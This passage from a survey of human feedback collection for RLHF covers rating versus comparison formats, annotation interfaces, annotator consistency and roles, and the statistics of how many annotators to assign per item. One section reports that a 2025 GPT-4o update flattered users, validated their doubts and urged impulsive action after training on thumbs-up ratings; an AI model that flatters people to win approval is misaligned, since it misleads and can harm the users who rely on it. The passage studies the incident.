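An answer that gets a higher rating than another should also win a direct comparison between the two. When it doesn't, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, call this the feedback inconsistency problem. To measure it, they turn each pair of ratings into a ranking (first answer better, second better, or equal) and check whether it matches the ranking that annotators gave directly. If both sourdough answers get a 5 and A then wins the comparison, the pair counts as inconsistent, even though the rating scale may have been too coarse to show a slight preference.

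People sometimes choose one option but give the other a higher score, which ties can't explain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that psychologists reported these reversals as early as 1971. Ratings and choices can therefore train reward models to favour different answers, even if the same people provided both.

Changing the format can also affect how well annotators agree. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, had six trained annotators pick the best of five summaries on a familiar screen. The annotators then used a new screen, where they could highlight words and rank as many of the best summaries as they liked. Each screen covered 500 articles, with three annotators per article. Average agreement on the top choice fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46.

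Ranking is harder than picking a winner, but the annotators were also new to this screen after six months on the old one. Practice probably explains part of the gap, since kappa reached 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. All the annotators called the highlighting tool useful, including one who never highlighted anything. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people hesitate to criticise their employer's new software, which is a good reason to log what annotators do as well as ask them what they like.

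In medicine, the better format depends on what the judges are asked to rate. For *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to judge 300 answers to 100 questions from real patients. Each question had one answer from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Three of the six judged each answer, either as a whole or by rating up to six randomly chosen sentences one at a time. The table shows their agreement, measured by a version of kappa. In the last column, an answer counts as incorrect if any rated sentence was incorrect, as relevant if any was relevant, and as mentioning a risk if any mentioned one.

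| Criterion | Whole answer | Separate sentences | Sentences combined into a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check a factual claim on its own but needs the surrounding text to judge whether a sentence is relevant. Risk is even harder to judge, because the physician has to think of warnings the answer should have included.

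The advantage for correctness may be smaller than it looks. The study used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance spreads answers evenly over the options. Suppose two physicians each call a random 95% of sentences correct and the rest incorrect. They would agree 90.5% of the time, and with three options Randolph's kappa would be (0.905 - 0.333)/(1 - 0.333), or about 0.86, even though they picked the incorrect sentences at random. Correctness scores were close to the maximum in the sentence format, so some of the high agreement may come from how rarely anyone found an error.

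The format also changed which answers looked best. When the physicians rated whole answers, their colleagues' answers scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4's and 0.93 for Llama's. When they rated individual sentences, their colleagues' answers scored 0.99, GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that length swayed the whole-answer ratings, since the models wrote more. That is plausible, but a short answer can also leave out something the patient needs even if every sentence in it is true. The sentence ratings are therefore better evidence about false statements, though the whole-answer ratings may be more useful for judging whether an answer is sufficient.

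Rating the sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating the whole answer. Rating three sentences per answer took about as long as rating the whole answer, and the results correlated above 0.8 with those from rating six. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the three sentences were among the six.

### Interfaces that split answers or group them

Shi and colleagues designed an interface, DxHF, to make long answers easier to compare. GPT-4 splits each answer into short claims that contain one piece of information each. Claims less relevant to the user's question appear in paler grey, and lines connect similar claims in the two answers. The annotator can still open the original texts, and makes a single choice between the two answers at the end.

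In a test of DxHF, 160 people recruited through Prolific each made five comparisons with it and five with a plain side-by-side screen. Accuracy was 61.6% with the plain screen and 66.3% with DxHF, a difference of about 37 correct choices out of 800. Comparisons took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. Among the 138 participants who were not fully certain of their choices, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points.

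"Correct" here means matching the label in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preferences that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. So the participants agreed more often with earlier annotators, who may have been wrong. The result also comes from only ten pairs, which all had answers of similar length and required no specialist knowledge.

A smaller study of 36 people tested the parts of the interface separately. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full version, 65.7% without the connecting lines and 63% without the grey shading. Each version received 108 judgments, so removing the lines led to one fewer correct judgment and removing the shading led to four fewer, differences far too small to show which part helps. One participant in the main study pointed out that people who read only the claims may miss the overall impression, and Shi and colleagues advise against using DxHF to judge tone, style or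 coherence. The software's choice of which claims to fade could also bias people's judgments.

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) present an interface for training simulated robots in which annotators compare groups of video clips instead of single clips. A circular chart shows clips of the robot in clusters of similar behaviour. The annotator picks two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and decides which group is better. From a group of five clips and a group of eight, the software draws eight preference pairs, so that every clip appears at least once. When the researchers used all 40 possible pairs, the robot often got stuck with a mediocre strategy.

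Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning tried to teach a simulated robot to hop to the right. They spent 21 minutes giving feedback with the groupwise interface and 21 with ordinary pairs. The groupwise interface yielded 86.7% more preference pairs, and 10.8% of its pairs contradicted the robot's true score, compared with 12.8% of the ordinary pairs. It produced the better policy (the robot's learned way of acting) in seven of the ten sessions. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, since ten tosses of a fair coin give seven or more heads about 17% of the time.

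In groupwise comparison, one decision about two groups generates several pairs, so the extra pairs are not extra judgments. In simulations that held the number of pairs equal, the method did worse than ordinary pairs when software chose the groups. It did best when a simulated annotator chose them, but its lead over ordinary pairs was not statistically significant, and the simulated annotator could see the true scores. Any real benefit may depend on people finding informative comparisons. The participants found ordinary pairs easier, and Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 clips at a time, which is too few to cover the range of answers a chatbot can give.

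### Teaching people to choose as the algorithm assumes

Developers normally pick a formula for how people choose and hope that annotators fit it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to get annotators to choose in line with such a formula.

Participants watched pairs of short trips by a delivery vehicle on a grid and said which trip in each pair they preferred. They had already learned how many points each event was worth. These points were the underlying reward, and they stayed the same whatever the researchers displayed or taught. In a simple version of the game, each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50.

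There are at least two sensible ways to compare trips. Partial return adds up the points within the clip. Regret measures how much the vehicle lost by not driving as well as possible, and takes into account where it ends up:

regret = best total from the start - (points in the clip + best total from the end)

Suppose two clips start eight moves from the goal, where the best possible total is 42, and last three moves. In the first, the vehicle collects three coins while driving away from the goal. It earns 0 points and ends 11 moves away, with 39 still available, so its regret is 3. In the second, it drives straight towards the goal. It earns -3 points and ends five moves away, with 45 available, so its regret is 0. The coin clip is three points better on partial return but three points worse on regret, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 95% of people will choose it if they judge by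 partial return and 5% if they judge by regret. A developer who assumes the wrong rule can therefore learn the wrong reward from reasonable choices.

The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards each rule. The table shows the share of choices that matched the rule, first in a control group and then in the group they tried to influence.

| What the researchers changed | Partial return | Regret |
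|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure for each trip | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught people to calculate it | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Changed only the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The displayed figures moved choices by 20 to 27 percentage points, although nobody told participants to use them. Real projects can't copy this, because calculating the figures requires the reward the developers are trying to learn. Training people and changing the question's wording are practical, but the groups were small, with ten people in each training group and nine in each wording group. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards partial return. Asking which showed better decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because most people already chose that way.

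Training also has limits. When people learned a rule in one game and then judged trips in another, the share of their judgments that matched partial return rose from 60.0% to 86.3%, but the share that matched regret barely changed (72.9% and 72.6%). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring.

For a chatbot's single answer, the two rules mostly lead to the same choice. They lead to different choices over a long series of actions, so the wording of the question matters more when people compare the work of AI agents. An annotator may prefer the agent that got a good outcome by luck or the one that made sensible decisions and was unlucky. To train a reward model on these preferences, developers need to know whether the annotator was judging outcomes or decisions. In the experiment, the researchers could hold the reward fixed because they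 had assigned it. When annotators judge by their own values, it is much harder to tell whether training them has changed their preferences or only how they express them.

### Whether there is a preference to record

All these formats are designed for annotators who have a preference, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often don't. They divide responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but has to enter something. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the wording or order of the questions brings to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misunderstood task. A genuine preference should stay much the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

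Their evidence comes from two public datasets in which people scored items on a 100-point scale. In the PRISM dataset, they found 44 cases where someone had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of these 44 inconsistent cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, including one where a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got scores of 87 and 54. In a wider set of 683 near-identical pairs, about 80% had scores within 15 points of each other.

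In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For prompts that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

The less consistent half of the annotators rated content as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of annotators therefore strongly affects the verdicts, but the new verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who scores everything between 90 and 100 can never be inconsistent by more than 10 points, while someone who uses the whole scale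 easily can. Filtering for consistency may therefore select people who find everything harmful. The researchers leave open whether it would produce a better reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that judgments about clear differences in quality probably rest on stable preferences, and that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract question. They are concerned about contested or unfamiliar subjects, such as political neutrality and emotional support.

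Gooding and colleagues cite figures from an early summarisation project that fit this concession. Researchers there agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. People answering at random would have agreed on half. Differences are clear only when annotators can check what they read, since a confident falsehood may look like the better answer.

The format matters here too, because both datasets consist of scores. Someone who doesn't know what 50 points means for a greeting may still reliably prefer the greeting to an insult. Even an unsteady preference can be useful, since a Bradley-Terry model can learn a weak preference for answer A from a person who chooses it over answer B in 75% of contexts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this variation when the person weighs real considerations differently from day to day, but object when it depends on the wording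 or the order on the screen.

Giving annotators the same item twice tests whether each person is consistent, but it can't reveal that they understand a criterion differently. One person may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both would pass the check, and their disagreement would look like a difference in taste. A team can detect these different readings by asking some annotators to explain their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest repeating a small subset of items, which seems a reasonable expense for projects on contested subjects and a low priority where one answer is usually plainly better.

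### Whose judgment the label represents

How much an annotator's own preference matters depends on why the developers want it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision gives the developers a reason to act even if the developers disagree.

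| Role | Whom to recruit | A question that fits | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Someone has misapplied the policy |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Someone is mistaken |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | The community may be divided |
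| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | People want different things |

An annotator with no opinion of their own can be a good extension of the designers if they apply the policy correctly, but they add little evidence of what the public thinks. Designers can overrule annotators who act as their extension whenever they like, whereas annotators have authority only if the designers agreed in advance to be bound by their decisions. Coyne argues that being hired as an annotator doesn't give someone this authority, and that a representative group has a better claim to it.

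Many projects mix these roles without noticing. A company might recruit whoever is available, test them against its own answers, and then describe the result as the public's values. Coyne recommends choosing a role for each criterion. A rubric suits this well because physicians can score medical accuracy while a sample of the public scores whether the tone is acceptable, whereas a single choice between two answers requires one group to judge both.

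### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer have usually not agreed to any of these roles. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

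OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply its written principles for their behaviour. The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on such ratings from ChatGPT. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledged that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

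This can happen even if what users like stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.4 higher overall (0.8 × 1 - 0.2 × 2). At 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

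OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company told its testers to look at tone and style but gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers still felt that the model was slightly "off". The company released it anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users and compare their reactions. Like the new training signal, those tests had the weakness of relying on users' immediate approval. OpenAI gave too little weight to the testers' unease, which was a different kind of evidence.

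After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would change how it collects feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone can't measure this, because most people click within moments of reading an answer, before they have acted on the advice.

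## How many annotators should see each item

A team also has to decide how many people will label each item. This number, called the overlap, multiplies the cost of every item. A team that can afford 3,000 labels would get 1,000 labelled items with Potato's default of three annotators per item, and 3,000 with Argilla's default of one. Which dataset is more useful depends on what the team wants to do with it, and on whether disagreement between annotators counts as error.

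### What a majority vote adds

Suppose annotators answer a question with two options, are each right 70% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. All three of a group of three are right with probability 0.343 (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right with probability 0.441 (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). A majority vote gives the correct label in both cases, so its accuracy is 78.4%. For any odd number of annotators m, each right with probability q, the formula is:

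accuracy of the majority = sum of C(m, j) × q^j × (1 - q)^(m - j), for j from (m + 1)/2 to m

Here j is the number of annotators who are right, and C(m, j) is the number of ways to pick them. Accuracy rises to 83.7% with five annotators and 87.4% with seven. Going from one annotator to three adds 8.4 percentage points, from three to five adds 5.3, and from five to seven adds 3.7.

Real labels show similar diminishing returns. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) used three datasets in which three people had labelled the emotion in each line of a dialogue. They hid one person's label and predicted it from one or both of the others. Adding the second label improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as adding the first.

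The formula also assumes that all items are equally hard. If annotators are right 90% of the time on half the items and 50% of the time on the other half, their average is still 70%, but a majority of three reaches only 73.6%. Voting improves accuracy only on the easier items, where it was already high, and accuracy on the harder items stays at 50%.

Shared errors limit the gain further. Suppose an unclear instruction leads every annotator to the wrong answer on 20% of items, and they are right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Individual accuracy is again 70%. A majority vote of three annotators is right 76.6% of the time, five 78.7% and seven 79.5%, but adding more annotators can't raise accuracy above 80%. If the instruction misleads most annotators but not all, voting lowers accuracy on the affected items. On an item that only 40% of people get right, a majority of three is right 35% of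 the time and a majority of seven 29%.

### Three thousand labels

Even when having several annotators label each item improves the labels, a team could spend the same money on labeling new items. For example, to find out which of two reward models is better at picking the preferred answer in a pair, it could label 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times.

Only the pairs on which the two models disagree affect the comparison, and on each of those exactly one model is right. A label with accuracy q gives the point to the right model with probability q and to the wrong one with probability 1 - q. The better model's lead therefore shrinks by a factor of q - (1 - q), or 2q - 1. With 70% accurate labels, a true lead of two percentage points shows up as 0.8 points on average. The random variation in the measured lead shrinks with the square root of the number of items N, so the strength of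 the signal relative to the noise is proportional to:

(2q - 1) × √N

The last column of the table gives the approximate chance that the better model wins the test, if one model is right on 82% of pairs, the other is right on 80%, and they disagree on 20%.

| Labels per item | Items | Label accuracy | (2q - 1) × √N | Better model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 70.0% | 21.9 | 84% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 78.4% | 18.0 | 79% |
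| 5 | 600 | 83.7% | 16.5 | 77% |
| 7 | about 429 | 87.4% | 15.5 | 76% |

A thousand triple-labelled pairs are worth as much as about 2,016 single-labelled ones, but they cost as much as 3,000.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, show that this also holds at accuracies other than 70%. Moving from one label to three multiplies 2q - 1 by 1 + 2q(1 - q), which is never more than 1.5. Labeling a third as many items divides √N by about 1.73, so the loss always outweighs the gain. This comparison is approximate because it uses a general bound on the chance of a wrong verdict. Their main proof uses Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which that chance falls as the test set grows. It shows that, with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better of two binary classifiers. They conjecture that the same holds for small budgets, and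 a numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exception.

The theorem assumes that the correct label is whatever a majority of all possible annotators would choose, so each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong on every item. It also assumes that annotators answer independently and that finding new items costs nothing. Label errors must not favour the worse classifier, which could happen if it had been trained on part of the test set and had learned the annotators' mistakes. In that case, labelling more items once each could make the team more certain of the wrong verdict, and having several annotators label each item could reverse it. Variation in difficulty must also not weaken majority votes much more on the items that the better classifier gets wrong. Dorner and Hardt leave open what happens with more than two classes.

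The assumption that items are free is easy to check in a real project. In the calculation above, if labels are 70% accurate, triple labelling breaks even with single labelling when preparing an item costs about 97% as much as one label. If items cost more than that, triple labelling is the better value. A new preference pair costs almost nothing to generate, but a medical scan requires a patient, and a log of an AI agent's work may take hours of computing to produce.

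Single labels are also poor for measuring a model's absolute performance, an exception that Dorner and Hardt make themselves. The reward model that is right on 82% of pairs would score about 63% against single labels and 68% against the majority of three. A team therefore can't compare scores from two test sets with different numbers of labels per item unless it corrects for the accuracy of the labels.

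### Translation ratings

The theorem covers right-or-wrong labels, but *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) makes the same recommendation for graded scores, based on real ratings of machine translations. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German systems and 13 English–Chinese ones. Three raters judged each system's translation of each of the 181 documents in the test. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings. They counted a method as stable if repeating the study kept every significant difference between systems in the same direction.

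Rating a given number of documents once consistently gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. This was partly because much of the raters' disagreement on individual documents averaged out across documents, so there was less need for a second rating of each one. Their rankings of the systems on a single document correlated only weakly (0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese, where 1 means identical rankings), but over all the documents they shared, the correlations rose to 0.69 and 0.85.

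When each item gets only one rating, it matters more who rates what. If one system's translations go to a lenient rater, that system gains an unfair advantage. Riley and colleagues found that having the same rater judge every system's translation of a document roughly doubled stability for German, compared with unrestricted assignment. A platform that assigns items at random doesn't ensure this. The study used expert raters who knew the task well and tested only one and two ratings per item, so it provides less guidance for crowdworkers or for many more ratings per item.

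### When disagreement is part of the answer

So far, we have assumed that an annotator in the minority is wrong. On subjective questions, a team may instead want a model to predict what share of people hold each opinion. Suppose 60% of people find a comment toxic. Model A predicts 60% and model B predicts 70%, so A is better. The team scores each model by absolute error, the distance between its prediction and the share of annotators who called the comment toxic.

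With one annotator, that share is either 0% or 100%. Model A's average error is 0.48 and model B's is 0.46, so B scores better even though it is the worse model. With three annotators, both average about 0.23, and B's error is still lower by less than 0.001. With ten, A scores better, with an average error of 0.12 against B's 0.14. Labelling thousands of similar comments once each would only make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion that B is better.

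In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied such measures through simulation, because hardly any public dataset has enough answers per item. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings, such as toxicity scores for social media comments, and used them to generate artificial annotators. One simulated model answered exactly as the annotators did, and another answered with some distortion. They then checked how often a significance test detected a difference between the two models at the usual 5% level.

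With a fixed total of labels, collecting as many as 100 per item could make the test more sensitive. When the metric was absolute error, even a test with 1,000 items required at least 25 annotators per item, or 25,000 labels, to reach significance. More annotators per item also helped with the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one distribution of ratings would have to shift to match another. Adding items helped more for a metric called Wins, which counts the items on which one model comes closer to the annotators than the other. Homan and colleagues found less benefit in measuring an item's average rating precisely for Wins, because small changes in that average often don't change which model is closer.

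*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulations to categorical answers. It compared accuracy, which checks whether the most common answers match, with total variation, which adds up the differences between the two distributions of answers. The distorted model's answers were 30% noise. The table shows the smallest budget that separated the models and the number of annotators per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

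| Dataset | Accuracy: labels | Accuracy: per item | Total variation: labels | Total variation: per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness across cultures (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

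When measured by accuracy, one or two annotators per item mostly worked best, in line with Dorner and Hardt's result, although the question with 12 categories shows that this may not hold for questions with many options. The best number under total variation was in the dozens or hundreds.

The annotator counts for total variation look less practical because they leave so few items in the test set. A budget of 1,000 labels at 120 per item covers eight comments, and 250 labels at 240 per item cover one tweet. Such small tests can work in the simulation because the worse model is noisier on every item. Real models tend to have particular weaknesses, such as sarcasm or an unfamiliar dialect, which eight comments would probably miss, so the simulations understate the value of varied items. The best number of annotators also depends on the statistical criterion. At the same budgets, one to eight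 annotators per item gave the narrowest confidence intervals for total variation.

Both sets of simulations also sampled as many answers per item from each model as there were annotators. A single answer shows little about a model's distribution of answers, so some of the apparent benefit of having more annotators label each item may come from sampling the models more often, which requires no annotators. Dorner and Hardt's classifiers give one fixed answer per item, so repeated sampling doesn't contribute to their result.

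*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), an article about these findings, argues that the customary one to five annotators per item are often too few, and that the metric should determine the number. The second claim has better support. Three to five annotators are more than a team usually needs to rank models by accuracy, but too few to measure how opinion divides on a single item.

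Valuing disagreement doesn't always require high overlap either. If the team scores the two toxicity models by squared error against a single annotator, model A averages 0.24 and model B 0.25, so the better model has the lower error. When each model outputs a fixed probability, only the average of the labels affects the difference between their squared errors. One label each on many comments then gives the right ranking, and spreading a fixed budget over more comments makes the comparison more precise. The same is true of logarithmic loss, the measure used to train reward models. High overlap is necessary when the metric requires an accurate estimate of how people label each item, for instance to list the comments that divide people most.

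### People who label many items

The simulations above treat every answer as if it came from a new person. In practice, one annotator may label hundreds of items, and a strict annotator is strict on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by resampling real annotators along with their answers. The DICES dataset suits this method because all 123 of its annotators rated all 350 conversations.

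When the simulation kept track of annotators across items, differences between models became harder to detect. With 5,000 labels on DICES, the p-value for accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models were equally good.) For absolute error, the best number of annotators per item rose from 40 to 100. In the toxicity dataset, groups of annotators had each labelled a batch of 20 comments. Accounting for these batches raised the number of labels needed to compare the models' accuracy from 500 to 2,500, although the best number of annotators per item stayed at one.

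Pandita and colleagues recommend that dataset creators consider using more annotators per item. But their DICES simulation has the same annotators label every item, so with one annotator per item, a single person labels the whole test set. The simulation therefore changes both the number of annotators per item and the number in the project, which a platform can set separately. For example, a platform can divide 3,000 items evenly among 100 people, with one label per item, so that each person's strictness affects 1% of the labels.

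The study's results also don't fit the rule that accuracy needs only one label per item. Even when annotators weren't tracked, accuracy worked best with 40 labels per item on DICES and 100 on D3code, compared with one and two in *Forest vs Tree*. The newer study resampled real answers instead of drawing them from a fitted distribution, and it also added noise differently, so it isn't clear which change is responsible. A team with a pilot dataset would learn more from resampling its own data than from copying either study's numbers.

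### Training data

When a model is trained on many similar questions about sourdough, each labelled by one person, the labelling errors can partly cancel out, much as they would if several people had labelled one question. This works less well when the labels are barely better than chance or when the model memorises individual examples.

The early evidence was mixed. According to Dorner and Hardt, Sheng and colleagues found in 2008 that, for certain decision trees trained on very noisy labels, collecting many labels per example worked better than labelling more examples once each. Lin and colleagues found in 2014 that the better approach depended on the subject and the learning algorithm's settings. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2018) showed theoretically that labelling many examples once each is better when annotator quality is above a threshold.

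Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, tested the effect of noise by adding wrong labels to a standard collection of handwritten digits. The noisier the labels, the more it helped to check existing examples again instead of adding new ones. The paper also suggests starting with few checks per example and adding more as training continues. According to Dorner and Hardt, Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that when fine-tuning modern language models with realistic amounts of noise, it was better to label more examples once each than fewer examples several times. These models have already learned a great deal about language before they see the labels, which may help them learn despite the noise.

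*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) reports a related result for search engines, using a fixed number of labels that each mark a passage as relevant to a query. Labeling one relevant passage for every query gave better rankings at the top of the results than labeling four for a quarter of the queries. This is only indirect evidence about overlap, because the extra labels came from a language model and marked new passages rather than repeating earlier judgments. It does suggest that a wider variety of queries is valuable even when the alternative is new information about the same query.

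The calculation changes if the model is supposed to learn how people disagree. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people labelled whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained a small language model on soft labels made from 3 to 100 of these answers per pair, then measured how much of the full improvement over majority-vote labels each number of answers produced.

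| Annotators per item | Matching the distribution of answers | Recognising which items divide people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The first measure depends mostly on how popular the leading answer is, which a few annotators are enough to estimate. Recognising a divisive item also depends on the less popular answers, which take more annotators to estimate. The gap between the two measures also appeared in a chatbot safety dataset, where three annotators achieved 90% of the improvement on the first measure and 62% on the second. For a team that only needs the top answer, even 100 annotators per item brought no significant gain in accuracy over the majority label (77.8% against 76.9%).

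Kohli kept the set of items fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether more labels per item or more items would produce a better model for the same budget. Going from 3 to 10 labels per item on the 2,179 training items would take 15,253 more labels, enough to label about 5,000 new items three times each.

### Mostly single labels, with a sample of repeats

A common compromise, called fractional overlap, is to have one annotator label each item and send a random 5% to 10% of items to a second. An average of 1.1 labels per item, for example, means that one item in ten gets a second label, so 3,000 labels cover 2,727 items and repeat 273 of them. Even if the team ignores the second labels, the signal for comparing two models falls only from 21.9 to 20.9, a much smaller loss than with full triple labelling.

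In return, the team can estimate how accurate its labels are. Two independent annotators with accuracy q agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 - q)². For 70% accuracy, that is 58%. Turning the formula around gives:

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement - 1))/2

The team can then use q to correct a model's absolute score, which it can't do with single labels alone. But the formula assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If the screen misleads both annotators, they will agree more often and appear more accurate than they are.

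The number of repeated items matters more than the percentage. With 273 repeated items, an observed agreement of 58% has a margin of error of about plus or minus six points, so the annotators' accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 76%. In a project with 30,000 labels, a 5% sample contains about 1,429 items and narrows the range to 66–73%. A small project may therefore need a larger share of repeats. The platform should also pick the repeated items at random, because agreement on items flagged as difficult is a poor guide to agreement on the rest.

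Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels per item on a small sample before the main project begins. Disagreement at this stage can expose an unclear instruction while it is still easy to fix. They advise switching to one label per item once the instructions and annotator pool are settled, if the test set will be used to rank models.

### Extra annotators where the first ones disagree

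When each label has to be right, for instance because a company will act on it, a team can save money by adding annotators only where they might change the result. The simplest version asks two people and brings in a third if they disagree. This always gives the same result as a majority of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. If annotators are 70% accurate, the first two disagree on 42% of items, so an item needs an average of 2.42 labels instead of 3.

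Another rule is to keep collecting labels until one answer leads by two votes. At the same annotator accuracy, this gives the right label 84.5% of the time and uses 3.45 labels on average. It is slightly more accurate than a fixed panel of five and costs about 30% less.

Dorner and Hardt suggest that adaptive rules like these could make repeated labelling more competitive for comparing models. Neither rule matches single labelling at 70% accuracy, by the approximation used above. With 3,000 labels, adding a third vote to break ties gives a signal of 20.0 and requiring a two-vote lead gives 20.3, compared with 21.9 for single labels.

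More elaborate rules estimate how confident the platform should be in each label and stop collecting labels once that confidence reaches a threshold. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) simulated ten annotators and a budget of 15,000 labels. Collecting five labels per item covered 3,000 items with an error rate of 0.86%, while a basic confidence rule covered 3,140 items with an error rate of 0.87%. The paper's own method labelled about 50% more items within the budget in one setting and 23% more in another. These savings depend on the platform's estimate of each annotator's reliability, which can be easier to make in a simulation than in real work.

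It can also be hard to predict where another label would help. Wen and colleagues tested rules for choosing which lines of dialogue should get an extra vote, with the aim of predicting the emotion labels on the next line. The rules worked better than spreading votes evenly only in datasets where the value of a vote could be predicted in advance. They brought no improvement in one of the three datasets tested.

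### What early stopping hides

Stopping once annotators agree on an item saves money, but it relies on the agreed label being right. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, two annotators will agree on the wrong answer for 9% of all items. These make up almost a sixth of the items on which the first two annotators agree, and nobody looks at them again.

The rule performs worst when the instrument causes the error. Suppose a misleading definition leads 80% of annotators to make the same mistake on certain items. The first two annotators will agree on 68% of these items, and 94% of the labels they agree on will be wrong. Because the platform collects extra labels only when the first two disagree, it will accept the wrong label for most of these items.

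Stopping early also distorts any record of how opinion divides. Suppose people are evenly split on a comment, and the platform stops collecting labels once one answer leads by two. Half the time, the first two annotators agree and the recorded vote is unanimous. Otherwise, the final count may be three to one or four to two, but it can never be a tie. On average, the winning answer gets 85% of the recorded votes. A model trained on these proportions would learn that people agree much more than they do.

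Adaptive overlap also affects agreement statistics. Contested items collect more labels than clear ones, so they get too much weight when agreement is calculated from all the labels. A team can avoid this by using only the first two labels on every item, if the platform stores the order in which labels arrived. To find errors that annotators agree on, the team can send a random sample of the agreed items to additional annotators. At least some of the sample should go to experts or to people working from a differently worded question.

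## Turning several answers into one label

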